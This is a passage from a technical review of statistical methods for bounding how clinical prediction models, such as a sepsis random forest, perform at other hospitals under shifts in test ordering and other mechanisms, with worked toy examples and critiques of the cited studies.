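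4. Apply both models to the part set aside, and mark each patient whose predicted loss is above the threshold for similar patients. Then repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn.

Write *ĥ*<sub>i</sub> = 1 for marked patients and 0 for the others. With equal parts, the estimate is the average over all *n* patients,

$$\hat R_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\eta(f_i)+\frac{1}{a}\big(\hat\mu(c_i,f_i)-\hat\eta(f_i)\big)_+ +\frac{1}{a}\,\hat h_i\big(L_i-\hat\mu(c_i,f_i)\big)\right].$$

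The last term replaces the predicted losses of marked patients with their actual losses, as in the corrected estimator for ordinary subpopulations. If the regression is correct but the threshold η is wrong, the estimate is too high, because any η gives an upper limit.

Subbaswamy and colleagues claim that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* if both models are accurate enough, but Li and colleagues dispute the proof. As with ordinary subpopulations, small values of *a* need a lot of data, and cautious regressions can underestimate the worst case.

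A yes-or-no variable such as test ordering can produce ties in predicted loss. In the toy example with age fixed and a size of 75%, the worst case consists of all the tested patients and half of the untested ones. But untested patients of the same age all have the same predicted loss, so a threshold selects either all of them or none. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a small random number between 0 and ε to each predicted loss. The resulting worst case differs from the true one by at most ε, which they set to 0.00001.

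### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to sepsis prediction in an emergency department. Their data covered 278,947 encounters over four years at Hospital A, of which 2.1% involved sepsis. They kept 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were 17 features describing demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, plus indicators of whether doctors had ordered each laboratory test.

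The analysis allowed test ordering to vary and kept age, sex and sepsis status fixed. It measured accuracy, the share of patients the model classified correctly.

A second hospital in the same network, Hospital B, provided a check. It had 96,574 encounters and a similar mix of ages, and 39% of its patients were female, compared with 42% at Hospital A. But doctors ordered lactate tests for 23% of patients at Hospital B and only 11% at Hospital A. They ordered white blood cell counts equally often at both.

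As *a* became smaller, the worst-case accuracy at Hospital A fell, and the share of patients in the worst subpopulation who had a lactate test rose, reaching 23% when *a* was 0.39. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore expected the accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the worst-case accuracy for a subpopulation of that size. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B roughly matched the worst-case estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval.

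This test is useful because few studies of worst-case bounds check them against outcomes at another hospital. But it covers only one pair of hospitals, both in the same network, and their doctors may have had similar training and used the same record system, so it cannot show how often the bound would hold.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also picked *a* = 0.39 to reproduce Hospital B's known ordering rate, rather than setting it in advance. A hospital could do the same, since it knows how many tests it orders, but there is no special justification for choosing *a* this way. If Hospital B's doctors ordered 2.09 times as many tests for every kind of patient, the shift set would already include Hospital B at *a* = 0.48, which would give a less pessimistic bound. If the increase was concentrated in some kinds of patients, even 0.39 might be too large to include Hospital B.

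The close agreement is also a little surprising, because the worst case for test ordering should usually be worse than what happens at an ordinary hospital. Perhaps something other than testing also lowered accuracy at Hospital B. Sepsis was one third more common there, at 2.8% of encounters, whereas the method assumed that the sepsis rate would not change. For a model that rarely flags anyone, this difference alone could reduce accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points.

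### What accuracy hides when sepsis is rare

A rule that never predicts sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A. The method holds the share of patients with sepsis fixed, so this useless rule would be just as accurate in the worst subpopulation of any size and would appear perfectly robust.

Missed sepsis cases, the errors that matter most, also have little effect on accuracy. If a change in testing made the model miss another quarter of all sepsis cases, its accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and concluded that the model was safe under a wide range of ordering patterns. The evidence does not support this conclusion, because sensitivity could fall a lot while accuracy fell only slightly.

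The method could give a better answer by bounding the model's sensitivity. When sepsis status is fixed, the adversary must select the same share of patients with and without sepsis, so the analyst can run the search on the patients with sepsis alone and count each missed case as a loss of 1. The estimated bound would be imprecise, though, because only about 210 of the 10,000 evaluation patients had sepsis.

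The timing of the data is also a problem. Records of patients with sepsis stopped at its onset, while those of other patients continued until discharge. A test ordered late in an uneventful stay could therefore help the model identify a patient without sepsis, but a doctor using the model earlier in the stay would not have that information.

### Comparisons with a robust model and a bedside score

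Subbaswamy and colleagues also trained a second random forest intended to be stable when ordering patterns change. They estimated the probability of each training patient's actual pattern of test orders, given demographics and sepsis status. They then weighted patients by the inverse of this probability, so that test orders in the weighted data looked almost random. A model trained on such data is less likely to rely on test orders as a sign of sepsis.

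This robust model did better than the ordinary one when each was tested on its own worst subpopulation. Its advantage grew as *a* fell, but was statistically significant only when *a* was 0.1 or less. When *a* is 0.1, a test that 11% of patients had at the source can become one that every patient has. The robust model's advantage is therefore clear only for changes in practice much larger than the difference between Hospitals A and B.

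The other comparison was with qSOFA, a simple warning score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The ordinary model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA in all of its own worst subpopulations. This comparison favoured qSOFA in one way, because the adversary chose patients for whom the model performed badly. But the model's advantage over qSOFA may be smaller in other subpopulations. To find the smallest advantage, the analyst would have to search for the worst subpopulation using the difference between the two losses, as when comparing two risk models at the same hospital.

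Accuracy is again a poor basis for the comparison. A score that flags many patients to avoid missing sepsis will have many false alarms and therefore low accuracy. The rule that never predicts sepsis might be more accurate than qSOFA as well.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also looked at what the worst subpopulations had in common. The smaller the subpopulation, the weaker the correlation between having sepsis and being tested. The model would therefore do worse at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively. A hospital could check this warning against its own test-ordering policy, which arguably makes it more useful than the worst-case accuracy.

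### Testing the healthy and not the sick

The correlation between illness and testing could plausibly fall somewhat, but Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) argue in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that the method can easily go further than is plausible. In their example, half the patients have a disease, and doctors order a test for 27% of the healthy patients and 73% of the sick ones. The test result follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.5 in healthy patients and 0.5 in sick ones. The model uses both the result and whether doctors ordered the test, and its accuracy is 75%.

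Now let test ordering shift, with disease status fixed. Since no value can become more than 1/*a* times as common, the highest possible testing rate among the healthy is 0.27/*a*, up to a limit of 100%. The same rule applies to going without a test, which 27% of the sick do at the source. The worst cases are:

| Subpopulation size *a* | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
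| 100% | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 75% | 36% | 64% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| Below 27% | 100% | 0% | 15% |

For any *a* below 0.27, the worst-case hospital tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The model treats untested patients as healthy, so it misses every sick patient, and it misclassifies most healthy patients because they have been tested. No hospital works like this, yet a fifth of the source population does not sound like an extreme subpopulation, and the value of *a* does not show what kinds of hospital it permits.

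The objection may apply to the sepsis study at *a* = 0.39, even though that value came from a real ordering rate. With this value, the testing rate among patients without sepsis could rise only to about 28%. Among patients with sepsis, it could fall to zero if it was 61% or less at Hospital A. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not report Hospital A's testing rate for patients with sepsis, and the overall ordering rate is little help in estimating it because only 2.1% of patients have sepsis.

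The toy example has the same problem at a size of 50%, where doctors test 88% of patients without the outcome and 33% of those with it. Fixing more variables does not help. The problem arises because the method limits how far each testing rate can move but not how the two move relative to each other.

### Shifts in log-odds

Thams and colleagues instead write down a formula for how a variable may shift and put limits on its parameters. They call the resulting collection of target populations a parametric robustness set. For a yes-or-no variable such as test ordering, let *p*(*f*) be the probability of a test for source patients with fixed variables *f*. The probability at the target is *p*<sub>δ</sub>(*f*), where

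$$\log\frac{p_\delta(f)}{1-p_\delta(f)}=\log\frac{p(f)}{1-p(f)}+s(f;\delta).$$

Here the exponential tilt applies to test ordering instead of the outcome. The shift function *s* determines which patients' testing can change and by how much. If *s* is a single number δ, the odds of a test change by the same factor for everyone. If *s* is δ<sub>0</sub> for healthy patients and δ<sub>1</sub> for sick ones, the odds can change by a different factor in each group. The function can also depend on age or other variables.

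A clinician does not need to think in log-odds to choose δ. For a uniform shift, each value of δ gives exactly one overall testing rate, so the analyst can ask how far that rate might rise or fall and then solve for δ.

Thams and colleagues suggest settling the limits in stages. The analyst shows clinicians the worst hospital in the current set and tightens the limits if they find it unrealistic. In the testing example, this takes three rounds:

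| Limits on the shift | Worst hospital | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Tests all the healthy and none of the sick | 16% |
| Extra change in log-odds for the sick of at most 1, no limit on the general change | Tests nobody | 50% |
| Same change in log-odds for everyone, overall testing rate falls by at most 20 percentage points | Tests fewer patients of both kinds | 69% |

This makes the shift set much easier to understand, but each round also makes the model look better. Thams and colleagues would show clinicians the worst-case loss together with the shift, so a team that wants to use the model might keep rejecting hospitals as unrealistic until the accuracy was acceptable. It would be safer to show only the testing rates until the limits are settled.

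The limits can also affect which model a hospital prefers. Thams and colleagues simulated a model that predicts disease from age alone, which changes in testing cannot affect, and compared it with one that also uses test orders and results. If the odds of testing could rise or fall by a factor of up to 4.5 for everyone, the full model still had the lower worst-case loss. The age-only model was better only after a very large drop in testing. Ignoring a changeable variable therefore discards useful information, which is worthwhile only if large changes are realistic.

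### The loss at a shifted hospital

For any given δ, the analyst can estimate the loss by reweighting the source patients. The weight is the density ratio, which says how much more common a patient's values are at the target than at the source:

$$w_\delta=\frac{p_\delta(f)}{p(f)}\;\text{ with a test,}\qquad w_\delta=\frac{1-p_\delta(f)}{1-p(f)}\;\text{ without one.}$$

In the toy example, 36% of older patients without the outcome have a test. If their odds of a test double, the share rises to 53%, so tested patients of this kind get a weight of 1.47 and untested ones get 0.73. Importance sampling then estimates the loss at the target as the average of weight times loss over all source patients.

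Reweighting the patients has two drawbacks. First, when many variables shift at once, or a continuous variable shifts a lot, a few patients get very large weights and the estimate becomes very unstable. Thams and colleagues show this for estimating the mean of a normally distributed variable after that mean has shifted. When it shifts by three standard deviations, the weighted estimate has over 800 times the variance of the alternative they propose. Second, the weighted loss can have many separate peaks as δ varies, so a search for the worst shift may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

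Their alternative is a second-order approximation, which replaces the true loss with a quadratic function of δ that has the same value, slope and curvature at the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[L]+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here *g* contains the slopes and *H* the curvatures. For a uniform shift in the log-odds of a test, with *O* = 1 for tested patients and 0 for others, they are

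$$g=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\operatorname{cov}(L,O\mid F)\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(L,(O-p(F))^2\mid F\big)\big].$$

The slope is positive if patients who have the test tend to have higher losses than otherwise similar patients who don't. The analyst can estimate both terms without weights by fitting one regression for the loss and another for test ordering, then averaging products of the residuals.

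In the toy example, let δ<sub>0</sub> be the shift for patients without the outcome and δ<sub>1</sub> the shift for those with it. The approximate Brier score is

$$0.14688+0.01805\,\delta_0-0.01727\,\delta_1+0.00235\,\delta_0^2+0.00288\,\delta_1^2.$$

The two slopes have opposite signs and nearly cancel if testing changes equally for everyone. Setting both parameters to 1, which multiplies every patient's odds of being tested by 2.7, gives an approximate Brier score of 0.153, compared with the exact value of 0.152. The toy model is therefore safe at a hospital that tests more patients of every kind, but not at one that tests the wrong patients.

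Thams and colleagues bound the error of the approximation. For a uniform shift in one yes-or-no variable, the bound is

$$\big|\text{true loss}-\text{approximate loss}\big|\le\tfrac12\,\delta^2\max_{0\le t\le1}\big|H_{t\delta}-H_0\big|,$$

where *H*<sub>tδ</sub> is the curvature at a hospital that has moved a fraction *t* of the way from source to target. If the curvature stays constant along the way, the approximation is exact. For the uniform toy shift just described, the bound is 0.004 and the actual error is 0.001. Calculating the bound requires losses at the shifted hospitals, though, so it does not avoid the reweighting that the approximation was meant to replace.

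### Finding the worst shift

The simplest limit on the parameters is on their overall length, ‖δ‖ ≤ λ, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Maximising a quadratic function within such a limit is known as the trust-region problem. The function may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, which usually makes the maximum hard to find, but for this problem there are fast algorithms that find it. When the maximum is on the boundary, it satisfies

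$$(\kappa I-H)\,\delta=g,\qquad \|\delta\|=\lambda,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and κ is a number at least as large as the largest curvature in any direction. In most cases the algorithm can solve the linear equations for a trial value of κ and adjust it until δ has the right length. The analyst can also use an elliptical limit, which allows some parameters to move further than others.

With λ = 1, the worst toy shift has δ<sub>0</sub> = 0.71 and δ<sub>1</sub> = −0.71. This doubles the odds of a test for patients without the outcome and halves them for patients with it. The approximation and the exact calculation both give a Brier score of 0.174. Doctors at this hospital still test patients without the outcome more often (61%) than those with it (50%). A log-odds limit can therefore also allow implausible hospitals, but the analyst can see which parameters are responsible and restrict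 them.

### The face-image experiment

Thams and colleagues tested the search on computer-generated faces. They trained an image generator on photographs of celebrities and used it to produce faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, lipstick or glasses. A classifier then predicted gender from the image alone. The shifts used 31 parameters to change how common each attribute was among people of a given gender and age. With λ = 2, a shift could change the odds of one attribute in one group by a factor of 7.4, or all 31 odds by a factor of 1.4 each.

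They repeated the search 100 times, each time with 1,000 new validation images. The classifier's original accuracy was 0.912. It fell to an average of 0.874 under the worst shifts found with the quadratic approximation, and 0.889 under those found by importance sampling. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. One typical shift raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and made lipstick less common among young women. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much.

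With larger limits, the results were less favourable to the approximation:

| Limit λ | True accuracy, shift found by approximation | Approximation's estimate of it | Importance-sampling estimate of it | True accuracy, shift found by importance sampling | Importance-sampling estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.463 |
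| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.130 |

At λ = 10, the approximation greatly underestimates the model's performance under the shift it finds, and importance sampling finds a worse shift. But importance sampling's estimate for its own shift is even less accurate, because the search tends to select values of δ where the estimated performance happens to be too low. The most reliable procedure was to find the shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by importance sampling. The resulting estimates were within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth at every limit.

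These estimates were all conservative, but that is not guaranteed. In a separate simulation with nonlinear data, both methods underestimated the loss after a shift. The approximation can also miss the worst shift, so its result is an estimate of a bad case within the limits, not a strict bound.

Because the experiment used generated faces rather than patients, Thams and colleagues could measure the true accuracy after each shift by generating new faces with the shifted attributes. They also knew which variables caused which, because they had written the program. The experiment shows that the search works when the analyst has described the possible shifts correctly. Unlike the sepsis study, it gives no evidence about whether real populations differ in the way the formula allows.

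### Choosing between the two shift sets

The two ways of limiting a shift treat rare and common practices very differently. The table shows how far a testing rate could move if *a* were 50%, and if the odds of a test could rise or fall by a factor of up to 4:

| Testing rate at the source | Possible rates, *a* = 50% | Possible rates, odds changed up to 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% to 2% | 0.3% to 4% |
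| 10% | 0% to 20% | 3% to 31% |
| 50% | 0% to 100% | 20% to 80% |
| 90% | 80% to 100% | 69% to 97% |

Under a subpopulation limit, a test that half of patients have can disappear or become universal, but a rare test can at most double in frequency. A log-odds limit never allows a test to disappear or become universal, but it lets a rare test become almost four times as common. If a target hospital might adopt a test that the source was only beginning to use, a limit on *a* could leave that hospital out of the shift set. For well-established tests, a limit on *a* is more likely to be too pessimistic.

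The log-odds version works only if the analyst describes the shift correctly. If testing differs by ethnicity and the shift function depends only on disease status, the worst case will not include that difference, and the bound will be too optimistic. The subpopulation method covers every pattern of shift in *C* given *F* within the limit, including patterns nobody thought of. It requires regressions for the loss and its thresholds, but no model of how doctors order tests.

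For yes-or-no and categorical variables, the log-odds version places no restriction on the source distribution. For continuous variables such as blood pressure, the analyst must assume a particular distribution from the exponential family, such as the normal or gamma. In return, several variables can shift at once, each with its own limit. A hospital could allow its age distribution to differ slightly and its testing to differ a lot, whereas the subpopulation method applies one value of *a* to all the changeable variables.

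Thams and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and a hospital could reasonably use both. The subpopulation search can find combinations of patients and practices on which the model performs badly. Clinicians can then say which of these combinations might occur at their hospital. The analyst can write a shift function that includes those combinations and estimate the loss within realistic limits.

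Neither method can evaluate situations that never occur at the source hospital, because both work by giving source patients more or less weight. If no source patient had a particular test, the odds of having it are zero, and multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero. Both methods also assume that the dependent variables follow from the others as they did at the source. If the target hospital's laboratory uses a less accurate lactate analyser, its results will differ from the source's even for patients with the same age, disease status and test order. To account for this, the analyst would have to let the lactate result itself shift, and even then could consider only values that source patients had.

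## Bounds from knowing which mechanisms differ

A hospital may have no good basis for choosing a subpopulation size or a limit on the odds of a test, but its doctors may find it easier to say where it differs from others. For example, they might say that they order lactate tests by their own rules and that their patients are as likely to have sepsis as patients of the same age elsewhere. Jalaldoust and colleagues derive bounds from such statements. Their shift set contains every target hospital that differs from the source only in the named respects, by any amount.

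### Drawing the differences

The method describes each hospital with a structural causal model, which gives every variable a mechanism. A mechanism consists of a function that sets the variable's value from its direct causes and unrecorded influences, and the distribution of those influences. A causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unrecorded cause. A selection diagram adds a marker *S* with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between hospitals.

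Suppose the outcome in the toy example is sepsis, and the four risk groups again come from age and test ordering. A plausible selection diagram is

$$\text{age}\to\text{sepsis},\qquad \text{age}\to\text{test},\qquad \text{sepsis}\to\text{test},\qquad S\to\text{test}.$$

The assumptions are in the missing arrows. No arrow runs from *S* to age or sepsis, so the target must have the source's age mix and its sepsis rate at each age:

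$$P_{\text{target}}(\text{age, sepsis, test})=P(\text{age})\;P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{age})\;P_{\text{target}}(\text{test}\mid\text{age, sepsis}).$$

Only the last factor is unknown, and it can take any value. The worst target hospital tests every patient without sepsis and nobody with it, which gives a Brier score of 0.248. The best hospital does the reverse, which gives a score of 0.092. The earlier search over test ordering, with age and outcome fixed, already reached 0.248 at a subpopulation size of 25%, so removing the size limit does not raise the worst-case bound.

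The range depends heavily on which mechanisms have a marker:

| What may differ at the target | Lowest Brier score | Highest Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Age mix | 0.069 | 0.225 |
| Test ordering | 0.092 | 0.248 |
| Sepsis rate at each age | 0.097 | 0.555 |
| Test ordering and sepsis rate | 0.046 | 0.696 |
| All three | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

These ranges use no records from the target hospital. If its records showed that it tests half of its patients at each age, the range for test ordering would narrow slightly, to between 0.101 and 0.239. The score of 0.555 occurs when every patient has sepsis, and even a rough estimate of how common sepsis is at the hospital would rule that out.

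Jalaldoust and colleagues call a quantity partially transportable if the source data and the diagram determine an upper limit for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[L]\le q_{\max}\quad\text{for all causal models that reproduce the source data and fit the diagram.}$$

If *L* is the model's loss, the lowest such limit is its worst-case performance.

### A worked example with a hidden cause

Bounds are harder to calculate when variables share a hidden cause. Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no variables and two source populations. To give the example a clinical meaning, let the variables be treatment and death, and let the hidden cause be how ill the patient is. The target shares its death mechanism with hospital 1 and its treatment mechanism with hospital 2. Hospital 2 treats 14% of its patients, so the target does too. Hospital 1 treats 77%, with these results:

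| Hospital 1 | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 72.25% | 4.75% |
| Untreated | 4.75% | 18.25% |

A classifier predicts death for untreated patients and survival for treated ones. It is wrong for 9.5% of patients at hospital 1 and about 5.5% at hospital 2.

The number of possible hidden causes is unlimited, but Balke and Pearl showed that only their effects matter. Every patient must belong to one of four response types:

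| Response type | When the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|
| Survives either way | If untreated |
| Dies either way | If treated |
| Dies only if treated | Always |
| Dies only if untreated | Never |

At each hospital, a patient may have any of the four types and may or may not receive treatment, which makes eight unknown proportions. The analyst then solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\;\; & P_{\text{target}}(\text{classifier is wrong})\\
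\text{subject to}\;\; & P_{\text{target}}(\text{type})=P_1(\text{type}),\qquad P_{\text{target}}(\text{treated})=P_2(\text{treated}),\\
& P_1(\text{treated, died})\text{ and }P_2(\text{treated, died})\text{ match the source data.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The two equalities on the second line express the shared mechanisms. They do not restrict which types of patient the target hospital treats, because the two hospitals may choose their patients differently. The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software can find the exact maximum.

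The classifier's worst-case error rate at the target hospital is 95.75%. Suppose that at hospital 1, 72.25% of patients survive either way and all receive treatment, 18.25% die either way and receive none, and 9.5% die only if treated, with half of them receiving treatment. These proportions reproduce the table for hospital 1 exactly. Now suppose the target treats 14% of its patients, all of whom would die either way. The classifier is then wrong about this 14%, the 72.25% who survive untreated, and the 9.5% who would die only if treated.

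Jalaldoust and colleagues, however, used a neural network to search for the worst-case error and report only 18%. This cannot be the maximum, because the target just described has a higher error and satisfies all of their constraints. Without the hidden cause, that target's error would be 18.6%, so the search may have stopped near that case. The correct bound is almost useless, even though the classifier is accurate at both source hospitals and the target shares each of its mechanisms with one of them.

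### Why the bound is tight

A bound is tight if some compatible target reaches it or comes arbitrarily close. When variables have finitely many values, any structural causal model can be replaced by what Jalaldoust and colleagues call a canonical model, which is built from response types. The canonical model has the same diagram and gives the same probabilities, including those for what would happen under a different treatment. Searching the canonical models therefore covers every possible target. Since canonical models are themselves structural causal models, the search includes no impossible targets, so the maximum over canonical models equals the maximum over all models.

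This argument is exact, but the calculation grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no causes has 2<sup>2<sup>*k*</sup></sup> response types: 4 for one cause, 256 for three and over 4 billion for five. The calculation is far too large for a sepsis model with 17 features unless the diagram is very sparse.

### Searching with neural networks

For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network. Its inputs are the variable's direct causes and random numbers that stand for the hidden ones. If two hospitals share a mechanism, they use the same network. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, has four steps:

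1. Discard every variable that cannot affect the loss, directly or through other variables.
2. Divide the remaining variables into groups linked by hidden causes.
3. If a source hospital shares every mechanism in a group with the target, estimate that group's distribution from the hospital's data and treat it as known.
4. For the other groups, adjust the networks to raise the target's loss while still fitting the source data.

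The third step can eliminate most of the search. In the toy diagram, the analyst can estimate the age mix and the sepsis rates directly and has to search only over test ordering. Any statistical model can supply these estimates, including one that is already trained.

In the fourth step, the search maximises the target's loss plus a weight Λ times the log-likelihood of the source data. A large Λ keeps the search from raising the loss by fitting the source data badly. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum is a tight bound in large samples if the networks are flexible enough. The proof assumes that the search finds the maximum, but gradient methods, which improve a solution in small steps, may stop before reaching it. The reported bound is then too low, and the model looks safer than it is.

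A Bayesian version draws random causal models that fit the data and takes the highest loss among them. Its results roughly agreed with those of the neural search, but this agreement is limited reassurance because random draws rarely include the most extreme cases.

### Tests on simulated data and coloured digits

In one simulation, the outcome depends on ten recorded causes and a hidden one. A variable *W* has the same hidden cause, and a later variable *Z* copies the outcome in 90% of cases and *W* in the rest. The mechanisms of *W* and the ten causes may differ at the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues compared three classifiers. The last column below follows directly from the definitions in the example:

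| Variables used | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Worst case, neural search | Worst case, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and *W* | 1% | 4% | about 90% | 100% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | about 20% | 20% |
| *Z* | 3% | 5% | about 5% | 10% |

The classifier that is most accurate at both sources has by far the largest worst-case error at the target. At the sources, *W* predicts the hidden cause almost perfectly, but that relation could reverse at the target. The usual advice to rely on the causes of an outcome is safe here but not the best, because *Z* is an effect of the outcome and the mechanism that produces *Z* does not change. A clinical equivalent of *Z* might be a symptom that a disease produces in the same way everywhere. The neural search ranks the classifiers correctly but underestimates two of the three worst-case errors.

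Another simulation concerns a hospital that wants to predict Alzheimer's disease and has no data of its own. The variables are blood pressure, treatments for hypertension and depression, the disease and one symptom. Only the mechanism that determines blood pressure may differ at this hospital. In the worst case, the models that used blood pressure did no better than chance, while one that used only the symptom did better.

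In a simulation of smoking and lung cancer, where the smoking mechanism may differ, three models all had a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.4. Jalaldoust and colleagues emphasise how stable this error is, but predicting a risk of 0.5 for everyone would give an error of 0.25.

The largest experiment is semi-synthetic, using real images of handwritten digits that the researchers coloured red or green. The task is to predict whether a digit is at least five. Colour matches the correct answer in 90% of images from one source and 80% from the other, and the target may have any colouring rule.

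| Classifier | Estimated worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both sources | about 0.95 |
| Group robust training, which minimises the higher of the two source errors | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that is optimal at every source | 0.65 |
| Guessing at random | 0.50 |
| Training on greyscale images | 0.25 |

All three standard methods relied on colour, so a target that reverses the colours makes them worse than guessing. Jalaldoust and colleagues also trained a classifier by repeatedly finding its worst target and retraining it on all the worst targets found so far. Its worst-case error was also about 0.25. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their method used the information that colour was the unstable variable.

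This search is also unusually easy because the researchers estimated the images' appearance from the source data, leaving only the share of red images for each answer unknown. The worst case then assigns each answer its more damaging colour. None of these experiments used patient records, so they do not show whether anyone can draw a correct diagram for two real hospitals.

### Shifts that no source hospital shows

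A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong at most 100% of the time. For a continuous outcome such as length of stay, there may be no worst case unless the analyst limits the size of the shift. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem in a linear model. At hospital *e*,

$$x_e=a_e+\text{noise},\qquad y_e=\beta_*^{\top}x_e+\xi,$$

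where *a*<sub>e</sub> is the hospital's shift in the covariates, β<sub>\*</sub> contains their true effects on the outcome, and ξ is the outcome's noise. Hidden causes may make the two kinds of noise correlated. The relation between recorded covariates and outcome can therefore change between hospitals, although β<sub>\*</sub> stays the same.

The source data reveal the true effects only in directions in which the source hospitals differ from one another. Suppose they differ in blood pressure but not in lactate. Analysts can then separate blood pressure's true effect from the influence of hidden causes, but they cannot do this for lactate. If the target's lactate levels are different, even the worst-case loss has no single value. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case twice, over all shifts within the limits and over all true effects that fit the source data. For a model with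 coefficients β, the result is

$$L_0(\beta)+\gamma\,(\beta_S-\beta)^{\top}M\,(\beta_S-\beta)+\gamma'\big(c+\|R^{\top}\beta\|\big)^2.$$

*L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at a baseline source hospital. The middle term covers shifts in directions already seen among the source hospitals. In that term, β<sub>S</sub> is the part of the true effects that the source data reveal, *M* describes the shifts and γ sets their size. The last term covers shifts in new directions, which are listed in *R*. Here γ′ limits the mean squared shift in those directions, and *c* is the largest possible size of the part of the true effects that the source data don't reveal.

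The last term is easiest to see with lactate alone. When lactate shifts by one unit, the outcome changes by lactate's true effect and the prediction changes by the model's coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the true effect could be as low as −1, these changes could differ by 1.5. With *c* = 1 and γ′ = 1, the shift can add 1.5² = 2.25 to the loss. Removing lactate from the model only reduces this to 1, because lactate still affects the outcome.

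The best model completely ignores new directions when shifts in them are large, but makes some use of them when the shifts are smaller, because these directions still help at hospitals like the sources. The source data cannot determine *c*, and the bound can be infinite if *c* has no limit. The target's covariate records can help set the size of the shift. The model also excludes shifts that act directly on the outcome, such as better treatment at the target.

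Kostin and colleagues tested the approach on gene-expression data from experiments that switched off individual genes. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained each model on undisturbed cells and on cells with one of the three predictor genes switched off. In the test data, the share of disturbed cells with a different predictor gene switched off ranged from none to all.

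Two existing robust methods, anchor regression and DRIG, did best when every test shift was of a kind seen in training, but did worse than ordinary least squares when the test data included unseen shifts. In that case, the model that minimised the new bound did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, even though real gene activity need not follow the linear model.

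These results show that the bound is a useful target for training. The experiment did not test whether the bound reliably limits the error, because it compared the methods' actual errors only with one another.

### When the diagram is wrong

A bound from a selection diagram depends on the diagram being correct, and data often cannot reveal a mistake in it. Suppose an analyst of the toy example draws an arrow from testing to sepsis instead of from sepsis to testing. The diagram then implies that the sepsis rate for patients of a given age and test status is the same at the target hospital, as in the earlier search that fixed only age, and the worst-case Brier score is 0.165 instead of 0.248. Both diagrams fit any source data on these three variables equally well.

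The causal direction is clear for a blood test, but less so in other cases. High blood pressure, for example, can both cause kidney disease and result from it. When the direction is uncertain, a cautious analyst can calculate the bound for each plausible causal diagram and report the worst one. Jalaldoust and colleagues suggest extending the method to partly known diagrams, and to sets of diagrams that data cannot distinguish.

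Omitting a marker can be even more harmful. If the target hospital defines sepsis more broadly, its sepsis mechanism differs as well as its test ordering, and the worst case rises from 0.248 to 0.696. An analyst with data from several source hospitals can check whether the unmarked mechanisms are the same across them, but the target's could still differ.

Adding more markers protects against this, but soon makes the bound useless. With a marker on every variable, the diagram gives no information about the target. Under the definition of Jalaldoust and colleagues, an error limit of 100% still counts as a bound. For the probability of an outcome after an intervention, *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses a stricter definition that requires a range strictly inside 0 to 1. The 95.75% in the treatment example would meet even this definition.

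The approach therefore suits hospitals that differ in a few well-understood ways. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that it is hard to draw any causal diagram for images and free text.

### Clinical uses and extensions

Clinical researchers have used causal diagrams more often to build models or explain why models fail than to bound their performance. *Towards a Transportable Causal Network Model Based on Observational Healthcare Data* (2023) combines selection diagrams with diagrams of missing data to predict cardiovascular risk in young women who have survived breast cancer. Clinicians assessed the model's predictions and explanations. Predicting patients' risks is a different task from finding the model's worst performance at another hospital.

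*Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) uses theory and simulations to study diagnostic models. It challenges the common belief that a model with the right predictors stays calibrated when the distribution of those predictors changes. In the toy diagram, this belief is wrong because a new testing policy changes the sepsis rate among tested patients.

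Ploddi and colleagues describe a method that removes the influence of unstable variables from a prediction model. They note that it requires knowing the causal relations among all the variables, including hidden causes. They also describe a study that used data from an Alzheimer's research project to build diagrams and then tested how well models would transfer under different conditions. The study relied mainly on linear models, and its diagram still needed checking.

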